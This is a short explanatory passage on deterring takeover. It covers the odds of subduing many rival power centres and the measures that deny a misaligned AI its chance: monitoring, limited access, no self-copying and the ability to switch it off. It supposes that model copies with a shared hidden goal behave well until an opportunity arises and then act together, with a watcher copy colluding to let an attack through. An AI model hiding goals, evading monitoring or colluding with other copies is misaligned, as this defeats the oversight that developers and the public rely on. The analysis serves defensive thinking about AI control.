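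Takeover is easier to deny than a pandemic in one respect. A virus spreads by itself once released, but a would-be ruler has to overcome every rival who could resist. If there are 20 independent centres of power and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of subduing each, its chance of subduing them all is only 12 percent. As with nuclear launchers, a shared weakness, such as dependence on the same AI system for defence, could raise that chance to nearly 90 percent.

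Denial against a misaligned AI means monitoring it, restricting what it can reach, keeping it from copying itself elsewhere and retaining the ability to switch it off. These measures could deter an AI that has something to lose, and they could also stop one that attacks anyway. But a developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and copies with the same hidden goal might all behave well until the same kind of opportunity appeared, then all act on it. Using one copy to watch another would add little protection, because the watcher might share the goal and let the attack through.
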